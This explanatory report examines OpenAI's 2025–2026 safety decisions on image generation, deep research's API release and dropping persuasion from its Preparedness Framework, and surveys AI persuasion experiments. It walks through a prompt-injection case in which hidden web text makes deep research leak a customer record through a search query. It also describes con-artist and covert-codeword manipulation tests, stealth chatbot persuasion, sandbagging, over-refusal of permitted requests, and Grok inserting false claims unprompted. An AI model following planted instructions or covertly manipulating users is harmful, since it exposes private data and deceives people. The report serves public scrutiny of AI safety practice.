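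OpenAI was strictest about children. At launch, users could not edit uploaded photos of real-looking children, including their own. A classifier sorted uploads into those with no photorealistic person, an adult or a child, and OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In testing, it correctly labeled 97% of the 1,113 photos of children but only 77.6% of the 919 photos of adults.

That second figure means the classifier could wrongly block many photos of adults. If 900 of every 1,000 uploaded portraits showed adults, the classifier would catch 97 of the 100 children at the tested rates, but it would mislabel about 200 adults. If it mistook most of those adults for children, adults would make up around two thirds of the people whose photos it blocked. The true share may be lower, because the test set could have included unusually many young-looking adults. OpenAI's choice to accept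 these errors is easy to defend, given what people might do with pictures of children.

### The case for looser rules, and the critics

Two days after the release, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, defended the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang described a shift from blanket refusals to "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm", and argued that AI companies' employees should not decide what people may create. In Jang's view, these employees easily imagine the worst use of a new ability but overlook its small everyday benefits, and they rarely consider what users lose when a company withholds it.

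The argument works well for some of Jang's examples. The earlier system had refused requests such as making a person heavier or making someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. A complete ban on swastikas would also block pictures for a history lesson.

It works less well for public figures, because the user gets the benefit and someone else bears the risk. Jang's answer was to let people opt out, because OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection. The difficulty of deciding who counts as a public figure had earlier been a practical argument for refusing to name anyone in photographs, but here it became an argument for allowing images of everyone. OpenAI also pointed to the benefits for satire and political speech, which a ban on drawing politicians severely restricts.

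Critics doubted that the opt-out would protect many people. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) warned in April that a more powerful, more accessible and less censored tool would add to fears about deepfakes. It noted that pictures of public figures were already flooding the internet, and that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. People who don't know about the opt-out are left unprotected by default.

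Journalists' tests showed that the safeguards were uneven. OpenAI's published rules allowed cartoons of adult politicians, but when a GZERO Media reporter asked for one of Donald Trump, ChatGPT refused on the grounds that it could not create images of real people at all. That was no longer OpenAI's policy. The reporter tried other wording and concluded that the protections were weak, though the mistake may have been the initial refusal.

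The change also raised suspicions of a political motive. TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation* noted that it followed years of conservative complaints about censorship in Silicon Valley, and that Republican congressman Jim Jordan had sent OpenAI and other companies questions about this that same month. OpenAI had already denied loosening its rules for political reasons. It said it had long believed in giving users more control, and that its technology was only now good enough for sensitive subjects.

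The technical part of that defense has some support. A list of names is enough to block presidents altogether, but a system has to interpret the picture to allow satire of a president and block a fake nude. But better technology does not explain why OpenAI relaxed limits on some abilities and not others. Lambert observed that ChatGPT's image tool was far more permissive than its voice mode, which still wouldn't sing.

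### Too popular for the free tier

OpenAI announced on 25 March that free and paying users would get image output, but it soon had to postpone the free rollout. Altman wrote on X that images were "wayyyy more popular than we expected" and that the free tier would have to wait, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Mind-Blowing AI Image Generator Won't Be Available To Most Users*. Free users got the feature about a week after the launch. UTS repeated a claim that, at one point, a million people signed up for ChatGPT within an hour.

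Capacity limits alone caused this delay, the only part of the wait that OpenAI clearly explained at the time. Unlike voice, the tool had no regional delay, and BGR reported that it was available worldwide on the first day.

The gradual release also confused some users, who thought they were trying the new model but were still getting pictures from DALL·E 3. At first, nothing on the screen showed which model had made a picture. Willison complained that OpenAI had made the same mistake with Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI then added a label to DALL·E's pictures.

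OpenAI promised developers access within weeks and released the model in the API as gpt-image-1 on 23 April 2025, 29 days after image output launched in ChatGPT. This was a short wait compared with the other cases.

### The rules in 2026

OpenAI has replaced the image model several times since. It released gpt-image-1.5 for ChatGPT and the API on 16 December 2025. In the Hungarian version of the announcement, *Megérkezett az új ChatGPT Images* (2025), OpenAI promised that edits would preserve details such as people's appearance. This makes the tool more useful for editing family photos, but also for making deepfakes. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September.

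In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company acknowledged that without safeguards the model's greater realism could produce more convincing political and sexual deepfakes of real people. It kept the basic arrangement of 2025, with checks on the request, on uploaded images and on the finished picture, and tested it with prompts designed to produce forbidden images:

| Mode | Images generated | Images that broke the rules | Caught by the checks | Missed |
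|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 658 | 27 |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 406 | 58 |

In thinking mode, the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. It often answered a harmful request with a harmless picture, so there were fewer violations to catch, but the checks caught 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. These effects nearly cancelled out, and in both modes a little under 1% of the images were violations that would have reached the user.

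OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5 against Images 2.0 on the same set of prompts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts led to an unsafe picture with the new versions, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The rates for the new versions were 0.35% and 0.71% for political images, and were highest for help with wrongdoing, at 2.86% and 3.27%.

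These rates are lower than those of 2025, but the prompts were different, so the drop doesn't prove that the safeguards improved. OpenAI also stopped publishing how often the system refused acceptable requests, and left that figure out of both 2026 cards. Without it, readers can't tell whether OpenAI reduced unsafe pictures simply by refusing more requests. The omission is unfortunate because Jang's case for looser rules was based on the harm of excessive refusals.

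The models' scientific knowledge has created a risk that barely existed for DALL·E 3. In 2023, red teamers asked DALL·E 3 for diagrams related to chemical weapons and got scientifically inaccurate pictures. In March 2025, OpenAI saw no need to repeat its Preparedness Framework tests for GPT-4o's image output. A year later, a bioweapons expert found that a few of Images 2.0's infographics were accurate enough to potentially help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded with safeguards meant for a model with high biological capability, and it now blocks images that break a special policy on biology. It kept these safeguards for Images 2.5, though that model stayed below the "high" threshold when tested on writing its answers inside a picture.

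OpenAI has also added invisible watermarks, which can survive when an image's metadata is gone because they are part of the picture itself. It added one to Images 2.0, and for Images 2.5 it uses SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API.

OpenAI's policies still prohibit deceptive images of real people, and the Images 2.5 tests included prompts for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". But neither card from 2026 mentions the March 2025 rules that let public figures opt out, refused to copy living artists and banned edits to photos of children. OpenAI may still enforce all three. In 2025 it said it would evaluate whether it could safely allow edits to children's photos, but neither card reports the result.

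## Was deep research kept out of the API because of persuasion?

OpenAI launched deep research for its highest-paying ChatGPT subscribers on 2 February 2025, but developers could not use the model until 26 June. Missing developer tools and an unreleased underlying model explain the delay better than concern about persuasion does. Persuasion might have been the reason, because OpenAI was rethinking how it assessed that risk when it published the system card, but the evidence is thin. The card does not connect persuasion with the API, and OpenAI was selling developers other models that it had rated just as risky.

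### An early o3 that browses

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), deep research ran on an early version of o3 optimized for web browsing. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The tasks required it to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code. Some tasks had a known correct answer, and a second model graded the open-ended ones against a rubric.

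A report took between 5 and 30 minutes, as OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explained, and the model did better the more it browsed. It answered 26.6% of the questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. (Deep research could search the web and run code during the test, so the comparison flatters it.)

OpenAI widened access in steps:

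| Date in 2025 | Who got access | Reports per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Pro subscribers ($200 a month), outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | 100 |
| 5 February | Pro subscribers in those countries | 100 |
| 25 February | Plus subscribers ($20 a month) | Plus 10, Pro 120 |
| 24 April | Free users, with a lighter version based on o4-mini | Free 5, Plus 25, Pro 250 |
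| 26 June | Developers, through the API | Payment by use |

The limits for 25 February come from Willison (2025). OpenAI lists the API release under 24 June in its changelog, but the models' full names contain the date 26 June.

Pro subscribers had the model for 23 days before OpenAI published the system card. In a note added to its announcement on 3 February, OpenAI wrote that it had rated the model medium risk and would publish a card when Plus users got access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI had quietly released o3 before it was ready.

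The announcement named the groups of subscribers who would get deep research next, but gave no date or plan for developers, and OpenAI didn't explain why. Unlike with live voice, OpenAI therefore didn't miss a target.

### What OpenAI wrote about persuasion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated deep research medium in all four categories of the Preparedness Framework, including persuasion, and a medium rating allowed release. In the system card, OpenAI argued that the model was "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns" because it used a lot of computing power, responded slowly and had low usage limits. Someone running a mass campaign would probably choose a model that was cheaper, faster and less wordy.

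OpenAI then wrote that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion. The real-world danger depends on how well a model argues and on how someone tailors the material to each reader, distributes it and keeps presenting it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had caught on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

The card's section on persuasion never mentions the API, and OpenAI did not cite persuasion as a reason in the launch announcement or when it opened access in June. The concern could plausibly have led to the decision, since a propagandist would want an automated interface for distributing material at scale.

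The current card is imperfect evidence of what OpenAI thought in February. OpenAI's web version has the original date, but its first table lists risk categories from the April 2025 version of the framework, so the page must have changed since it was first published. The wording on persuasion is the same in the web page and the PDF.

### Arguing, conning and tricking

OpenAI ran three persuasion tests. One of them, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In OpenAI's example, the poster thinks guests should take their shoes off by default. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the reply that convinced them.

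OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive human replies, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 grades and converted them to a percentile, the probability that a random AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human one.

Suppose a model writes two replies, graded 4 and 5, and five people write replies graded 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The AI reply has the higher grade in nine of the ten possible AI-human pairs, and in the tenth both have a 4. This puts the model at the 90th percentile, or at the 95th if a tie counts as half a win. OpenAI did not explain how it handled ties, which would be common on a five-point scale unless it averaged several grades for each reply.

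Deep research and every other model in the comparison scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI would have considered a model far better than humans only above the 95th. The scores are somewhat more impressive because OpenAI had picked the human replies for being persuasive. But the percentile measures how often a model's reply beats a human's, not by how much. If every human reply got a 3 and every AI reply got a 4, the model would be at the 100th percentile with a lead of one point.

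The other two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, deep research played a con artist and GPT-4o played the mark, who had just received $100 and had instructions to be rational about it. Deep research got a payment in 36% of 1,000 conversations. OpenAI tracked the amounts separately because that rate counts payments of any size. OpenAI also noted that safety training might lower a model's score on this test.

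In the word game MakeMeSay, a manipulator model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and has to get GPT-4o to say it in conversation. The manipulator loses if it says the word first, or if GPT-4o guesses it when asked at the end. OpenAI ran 32 conversations for each codeword. Deep research won 24% of them, fewer than GPT-4o did as the manipulator, while o3-mini won 62%.

That last result makes persuasion a less convincing explanation for OpenAI keeping deep research out of the API. OpenAI had been selling API access to o3-mini, the model that did best at covert manipulation, since 31 January. Deep research did much worse on the same test.

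### What the three tests miss

None of the tests measured whether anyone changed their mind. The ChangeMyView evaluators judged how persuasive a reply was, which is only indirect evidence that it would persuade someone. OpenAI had used a more direct test the year before, when it asked people about their own political views before and after they talked to GPT-4o.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test closer to that design. Its 8,913 participants had multi-turn conversations with one of ten models on nine topics, such as whether to end animal testing of cosmetics. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved and counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, so their success rates include people whose opinions barely changed. But a small shift in a real person's opinion is better evidence of persuasion than a high grade from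 an evaluator.

In a related criticism, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that many persuasion studies really test whether an AI can write as well as a person (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 414*). He contrasted them with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers.

GPT-4o also differs from a real victim. It had not earned the $100 it held, and OpenAI had trained it to be helpful. A real person might be more suspicious, or might be lonely or frightened in ways a con artist could exploit. The test can't show which of these differences matters more.

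OpenAI ran MakeMePay and MakeMeSay with deep research's browsing switched off because neither game required outside information. Switching it off was reasonable for comparing models, but it removed the ability that set deep research apart. A human con artist would first look up the target's job, family and recent purchases. OpenAI tested separately whether deep research would reveal personal information, but did not combine that test with the persuasion tests.

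Another question is whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful at all. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a benchmark that counts attempts at persuasion, successful or not. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts on topics that nearly everyone would consider harmful. OpenAI's games don't measure a model's willingness to persuade people of harmful things, because deception is part of the role the model is playing. OpenAI did train deep research to refuse political persuasion tasks, but reported no score for those refusals in the card's section on persuasion.

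These gaps support OpenAI's decision to rethink its methods, but they apply equally to models developers could already use, so they don't show that deep research was especially dangerous.

### Would API access have added much risk?

One argument for treating the API as riskier is that a developer's program can send thousands of requests overnight and pass the results to other software. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) presents such a program, built for policy debates, and describes how someone could misuse a similar one. They could add profiles of the people they want to reach, generate arguments aimed at each person's biases, measure which versions work, and improve them automatically. They could also flood online forums with well-sourced replies to create a false impression of consensus.

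Citations make the problem worse because readers may trust a reply with six sources without checking any of them. API use can also be hard to spot, since readers of a website or social media account don't see which model wrote the text. But this is equally true when someone copies text out of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's argument that deep research is too slow and expensive for mass campaigns is sound if the model has to write every message. But speed and cost would hardly matter if a campaign used it only to prepare a thorough briefing, then had a cheap model turn that briefing into thousands of short posts. Keeping deep research out of the API would not have stopped such a campaign, because it would need only a few reports, and anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could get those in February.

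API access matters more when every target needs separate research. In June, OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* priced a million input tokens at $10 for the o3 version and $2 for the o4-mini version, with output at four times as much. One developer replied that a single request had used a million tokens and returned nothing. At a million tokens per voter, researching 10,000 voters would cost at least $100,000 with o3, or $20,000 with o4-mini. A state or a well-funded political group could easily afford either.

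ChatGPT was not obviously more expensive, though. A Pro subscriber who used all 100 monthly reports at launch paid $2 for each, so 100 accounts could have produced 10,000 reports in a month for $20,000. Keeping OpenAI from noticing 100 accounts that all requested voter profiles would have been harder. The API would have removed most of the inconvenience of running that many accounts, although OpenAI can monitor API customers too.

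OpenAI assumed that propagandists would want a less verbose model, but later evidence casts doubt on this. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes research in which AI beat expert human persuaders by supplying more information quickly. With coaching, the experts could tie an AI that had to write at human speed and length. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Length may therefore be an advantage, especially for a model that can find hundreds of sources.

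The same research supports OpenAI's point about speed, since a model that takes ten minutes to reply can't supply anything quickly in a live conversation. GPT-4o was among the more persuasive models in that research, and developers had been able to use it since May 2024, so a propagandist choosing a model in February 2025 had little reason to wait for deep research in the API.

OpenAI's argument is also somewhat circular. OpenAI itself chose the low usage limits that made deep research a poor tool for mass persuasion, and it planned to raise them once it had a cheaper version. If those limits were an important safeguard, releasing deep research in the API would have weakened it, and a cautious company might have waited. This is probably the best version of the persuasion explanation, though it would be more convincing if OpenAI had treated other models the same way.

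A medium rating for persuasion was not enough to keep a model out of the API. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers on 27 February, two days after it published the deep research system card. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) gave that model the same medium rating for persuasion as deep research and listed similar safeguards, including training on political persuasion tasks and monitoring for influence operations. Internal testers had described GPT-4.5 as "warm, intuitive, and natural", qualities that seem more useful for winning people's trust than a long report with citations.

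### Missing tools and an unreleased model

Developers would have had trouble using deep research in February even if OpenAI had offered it. The API version runs on the Responses API, an interface for building agents, and needs at least one source of information to search. OpenAI's changelog shows when the parts arrived:

| Date in 2025 | What developers got |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The Responses API, with web search and file search |
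| 16 April | o3 and o4-mini |
| 20 May | Connections to outside data sources, and a tool for running code, in the Responses API |
| 10 June | Lower prices for o3 |
| 24–26 June | Deep research and webhooks |

Webhooks are messages that OpenAI sends to a developer's server when a task finishes. They matter for deep research because a report can take half an hour, and most software times out long before then. Without webhooks, a program has to check repeatedly whether the report is done. OpenAI released them alongside deep research and recommended using the two together.

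The order of events is consistent with OpenAI delaying the API release until the tools deep research needed were ready, but it doesn't prove this. OpenAI might have built those tools sooner if it had wanted developers to have deep research in March. It could also have released a rougher version without webhooks.

Another likely reason is that o3 was unfinished. API access to deep research in February would have given developers a version of OpenAI's best reasoning model two months before its launch. They could have tested it systematically and published the results before OpenAI had finished the model. ChatGPT subscribers could do some of this too, but 100 requests a month were too few for systematic testing.

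Cost explains the limit on subscribers' use of deep research better than it explains the lack of API access. OpenAI called deep research "very compute intensive" at launch, and Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* attributed the limit of 100 reports to that expense. But API customers pay for what they use, so OpenAI could have charged them the full cost. A shortage of computing power would have been harder to solve with pricing, because a few large customers could have used capacity that OpenAI needed for subscribers.

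OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Before the API release, one user in the OpenAI forum discussion *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?* guessed that deep research was more valuable to OpenAI as a reason to buy an expensive subscription. The user reasoned that many subscribers would never use their full allowance, which would keep the average cost low. This is plausible, but the user had no inside information.

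### Leaked data and personal profiles

Some of the risks OpenAI described in the card apply to the API more directly than persuasion does. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the model may follow them. Before OpenAI added safeguards, text attacks worked 1.5% to 4% of the time, and attacks with images worked up to 18.5% of the time. Afterward, OpenAI recorded one success in nearly 1,000 text attempts and one in 181 attempts with images. It expected real attacks to be more sophisticated than its tests.

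The damage from an attack depends on what the model can reach. At launch, deep research in ChatGPT could read only the open web and files that users uploaded. Developers can connect it to a company's internal data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside sources. In its guide for developers, OpenAI's *Deep research*, the company shows how this could go wrong:

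1. A sales program gives the model a customer's record and asks it to research the customer's company.
2. The model opens an attacker's web page, which contains invisible text telling it to include the record in its next search.
3. The model obeys, and the customer's name and email address leave the company inside a search query.

OpenAI tells developers that no automated filter will catch every attack. It recommends connecting only to trusted servers, keeping logs, and splitting sensitive work into two stages so the model never has access to private data and the web at the same time. Yet developers can't require a person to approve each request deep research makes to an MCP server. OpenAI reasons that approval adds less when the model is only searching and reading, but its own example shows that a search can leak data.

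Since OpenAI opened the API with this problem unsolved, it can't have made a complete solution a condition of release. It may still have spent part of the spring on the safeguards and the guidance. The same is true of privacy, where the concern was that deep research could collect scattered facts about someone into a revealing profile. OpenAI tested the model on 55 prompts written by people and 200 synthetic ones:

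| Prompts about personal data | Released model | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (55) | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic (200) | 0.98 | 0.78 |

A perfect score is 1. The safeguards helped a lot, but even a 2% failure rate produces many failures when a program sends the requests. Automation therefore raises at least as much concern about privacy as about persuasion, and OpenAI had measured the failure rate for privacy. It did not give privacy as a reason for keeping the model out of the API either.

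### What had changed by June

By the time developers got access, OpenAI had launched o3, cut its price, built the missing tools and made a cheaper version of deep research. In April, it had also removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, which may have allowed the release if persuasion had been delaying it. But the release came more than two months later, on the same day as the webhooks, which fits the technical explanation better.

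OpenAI's June announcement did not mention persuasion or any new way of assessing it. Nor did the company say it had made the models safer for developers. *Two new additions to the API*, another post on OpenAI's forum, described the API models as the same ones that powered deep research in ChatGPT, with the same post-training. The main difference was the software around them. ChatGPT uses another model to ask the user clarifying questions and rewrite the request before research begins, while API developers must build those steps themselves if they want them.

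Developers' first complaints were about money. Some had set the maximum output length too low and paid for requests that returned nothing. One who had switched an ordinary search task from GPT-4.1 to o3 stopped it after a day because the cost had "completely skyrocketed". For most developers, price probably limited mass use more than OpenAI's safety rules did.

In February 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect deep research to any app or MCP server, which gave them some of the access to private data that developers already had. OpenAI shut down both of the separate deep research models in its API on 23 July 2026, less than 13 months after releasing them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the recommended replacement, as it does for GPT-5 and o3.

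## Why did OpenAI stop treating persuasion as a release-deciding risk?

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that could stop it from releasing a model. It said persuasion did not fit its new criteria for tracking a risk, but never said which of the five it failed. The best argument for the change is that tests before release poorly predict how much a model will sway people in practice, and an eight-week experiment from November 2026 supports this. That argument did not require OpenAI to stop tracking persuasion altogether, but it did so anyway. A little over a year later, researchers found that AI models could out-persuade champion debaters.

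### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's 2023 rule against releasing models that scored high on persuasion did not block GPT-4o, deep research or GPT-4.5, because all three scored medium. The second version of the rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no low or medium level, because OpenAI considered those ratings irrelevant to how the framework worked in practice. Dropping persuasion mainly affected later models, whose release no longer depended on their persuasion scores.

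OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
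- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion did not, and it is also not one of the five "research categories" that OpenAI studies in case they need tracking later. Those include nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

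OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed three measures that would deal with persuasion instead. The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricted the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it would keep investigating misuse, including influence operations. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its work on C2PA records and its support for Florida and California bills on the provenance of AI content.

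These measures are useful, but none of them sets a point at which OpenAI has to hold a model back. A C2PA record of where an image came from can help expose a fake photo, but a persuasive chat message usually carries no such record. Rules for customers also don't restrict persuasion by the company that runs the chatbot. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI's revision, the rival chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

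### Does persuasion fail the criteria?

Persuasion easily passes the plausibility test, because a model that talked enough people out of a vaccine during an epidemic could cause thousands of deaths.

The risk from AI persuasion probably also counts as net new. In 2021 a propagandist could post the same message a million times but couldn't afford a separate conversation with each of a million people. OpenAI's wording allows for differences in scale and cost, so the risk can be net new even though propaganda is old.

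The severity criterion is harder for persuasion to meet. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a manipulated election would count only if it led to something like a war or an economic collapse. The company's explanation refers to its "specific definition of severe harms", so it may have mainly had this criterion in mind. However, the definition can't explain the change by itself, because the 2023 framework defined catastrophic risk in much the same way and still included persuasion.

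Researchers can measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion, but that is far from a test that tracks severe harm. This is a good reason not to let a persuasion score decide a release, but it doesn't justify leaving persuasion out of the research categories, which OpenAI created partly for risks it could not yet measure rigorously. Those categories include nuclear weapons, even though OpenAI says nobody can fully study that risk outside a classified setting.

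The remaining requirement is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, considered this the only technical explanation for the exclusion. Persuasion may not meet the requirement because opinions usually change slowly, opponents can respond, and voters can change their minds before the next election. But some consequences last much longer than the opinions that caused them, as when an elected government stays in power for years after its voters have changed their minds.

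### The defense and the critics

An unnamed AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI defended the decision in Fortune (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, and argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

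Persuasion can fairly be called "ambivalent," since the same skill that helps a propagandist helps a chatbot talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Training models to be unpersuasive would also make them worse teachers. OpenAI's defense is weaker where it relies on terms of service, which mostly restrain people who intend to follow them. Monitoring can catch some of the people who don't, but only after they have started and only on OpenAI's own systems. Monitoring also doesn't have to replace testing, since OpenAI does both for cybersecurity.

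Mowshowitz objected that society can't respond to a model at the old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. People whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the damage, and the model could persuade them that it isn't dangerously persuasive. Mowshowitz also put OpenAI's reasoning to the company's own model o3, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least a research category. (A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is not worth much as evidence.)

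No published experiment has found a model anywhere near that critical level, so the argument about self-protecting persuasion is speculative, though it doesn't depend on such a model existing. Mowshowitz also argues, more practically, that a company should track a risk before it becomes serious, and OpenAI didn't explain why even making persuasion a research category would have been too much.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Fortune that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. This is a good criticism of judging the risk by its effect on an average adult, but a weaker one of the framework, which covers only harm on a very large scale. The persuasion tests OpenAI had been running were not designed to detect harm to children either,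 so OpenAI would need different tests to address her concern, even if it brought the old ones back.

Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs." That judgment has held up well. He also wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue, but there is no sign that persuasion was blocking a profitable model at the time. The change did free OpenAI from a rule that might have been expensive later.

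Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about companies deprioritizing risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them. OpenAI's own results gave her concern some support. Deep research scored in the same range as older models on persuasive writing. But GPT-4.5, released two days after OpenAI published the deep research system card, had the highest success rates of any model in OpenAI's comparison on the con-artist and codeword games. Newer experiments have also tended to support her concern.

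### What experiments have found since

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (July 2025) reports that bigger models are more persuasive. The researchers compared models by the computing power used to train them, relying on outside estimates for companies that keep this secret, such as OpenAI. They also trained models specifically to persuade, which made them substantially more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to teach a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each turn would change someone's belief. A developer can use a predictor like this to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

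A test of the standard model before release can underestimate what a propagandist would get from a specially trained one, which is an argument against relying on such tests. The researchers also got gains from open models that anyone can download, so OpenAI can control only part of the risk. But the results also suggest that the risk grows with each generation of models, which is a reason to keep measuring it.

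In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much better human persuaders than OpenAI had used. These are the experiments Clark summarized, in which experts could tie only with an AI limited to human speed and length. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic.

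| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Roughly the top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

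OpenAI's 2023 levels would have been hard to apply to this result because they left a wide gap between a randomly chosen person (medium) and a "country-wide change agent" (high). A model that beats a champion debater is clearly past medium, but winning a 14-minute chat doesn't show that it has reached high. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to decide where in that gap to set the limit.

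Five to ten months later, the 12.9-point shift the AI produced had shrunk to 1.9 points, about 15% of the original. This supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is usually remediable. The fading is less reassuring if the conversation takes place the day before an election or persuades someone to do something irreversible.

Some newer research therefore measures actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with a frontier model instructed to get them to sign one of eight real British petitions. The researchers also measured donations and how much effort people put into a clicking task that raised money. Hackenburg and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that AI can move people to sign petitions and give money. They also ran the fundraising experiment that Clark summarized, and they put AI's advantage over the canvassers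 at more than three to one.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation on a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a ChatGPT-like service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups:

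1. A stealth group, whose chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
2. A control group with an ordinary chatbot.
3. A group with the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and AI. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had heard about it after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%.

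| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a stealth effect of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny, and its margin of error reaches down to zero. If the biased chatbot changed only the views of people who heard about basic income, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

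The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterward. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. The shift was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% remained. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be around 0.22 after three weeks, more than six times the stealth effect.

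Personalization did not make the stealth chatbot persuasive. Participants who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their old assistant, and their trust in the new service grew during the first month. But the chatbot had few chances to use personalization, so the result does not show that it is useless. The value of targeting also seems to depend on the issue. Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which messages about basic income worked whether or not researchers had optimized them, while opinions on an immigration policy clearly shifted only when the messages were targeted.

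Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had raised a similar doubt earlier. The finding applies best to a company that secretly biases its own assistant. But an influence operation can start the conversation and choose the subject, and campaigns in some countries already send enormous numbers of text messages. Recipients can ignore those messages, but the experiment didn't test how many would. A one-point shift could decide a close election if it were real and affected enough voters.

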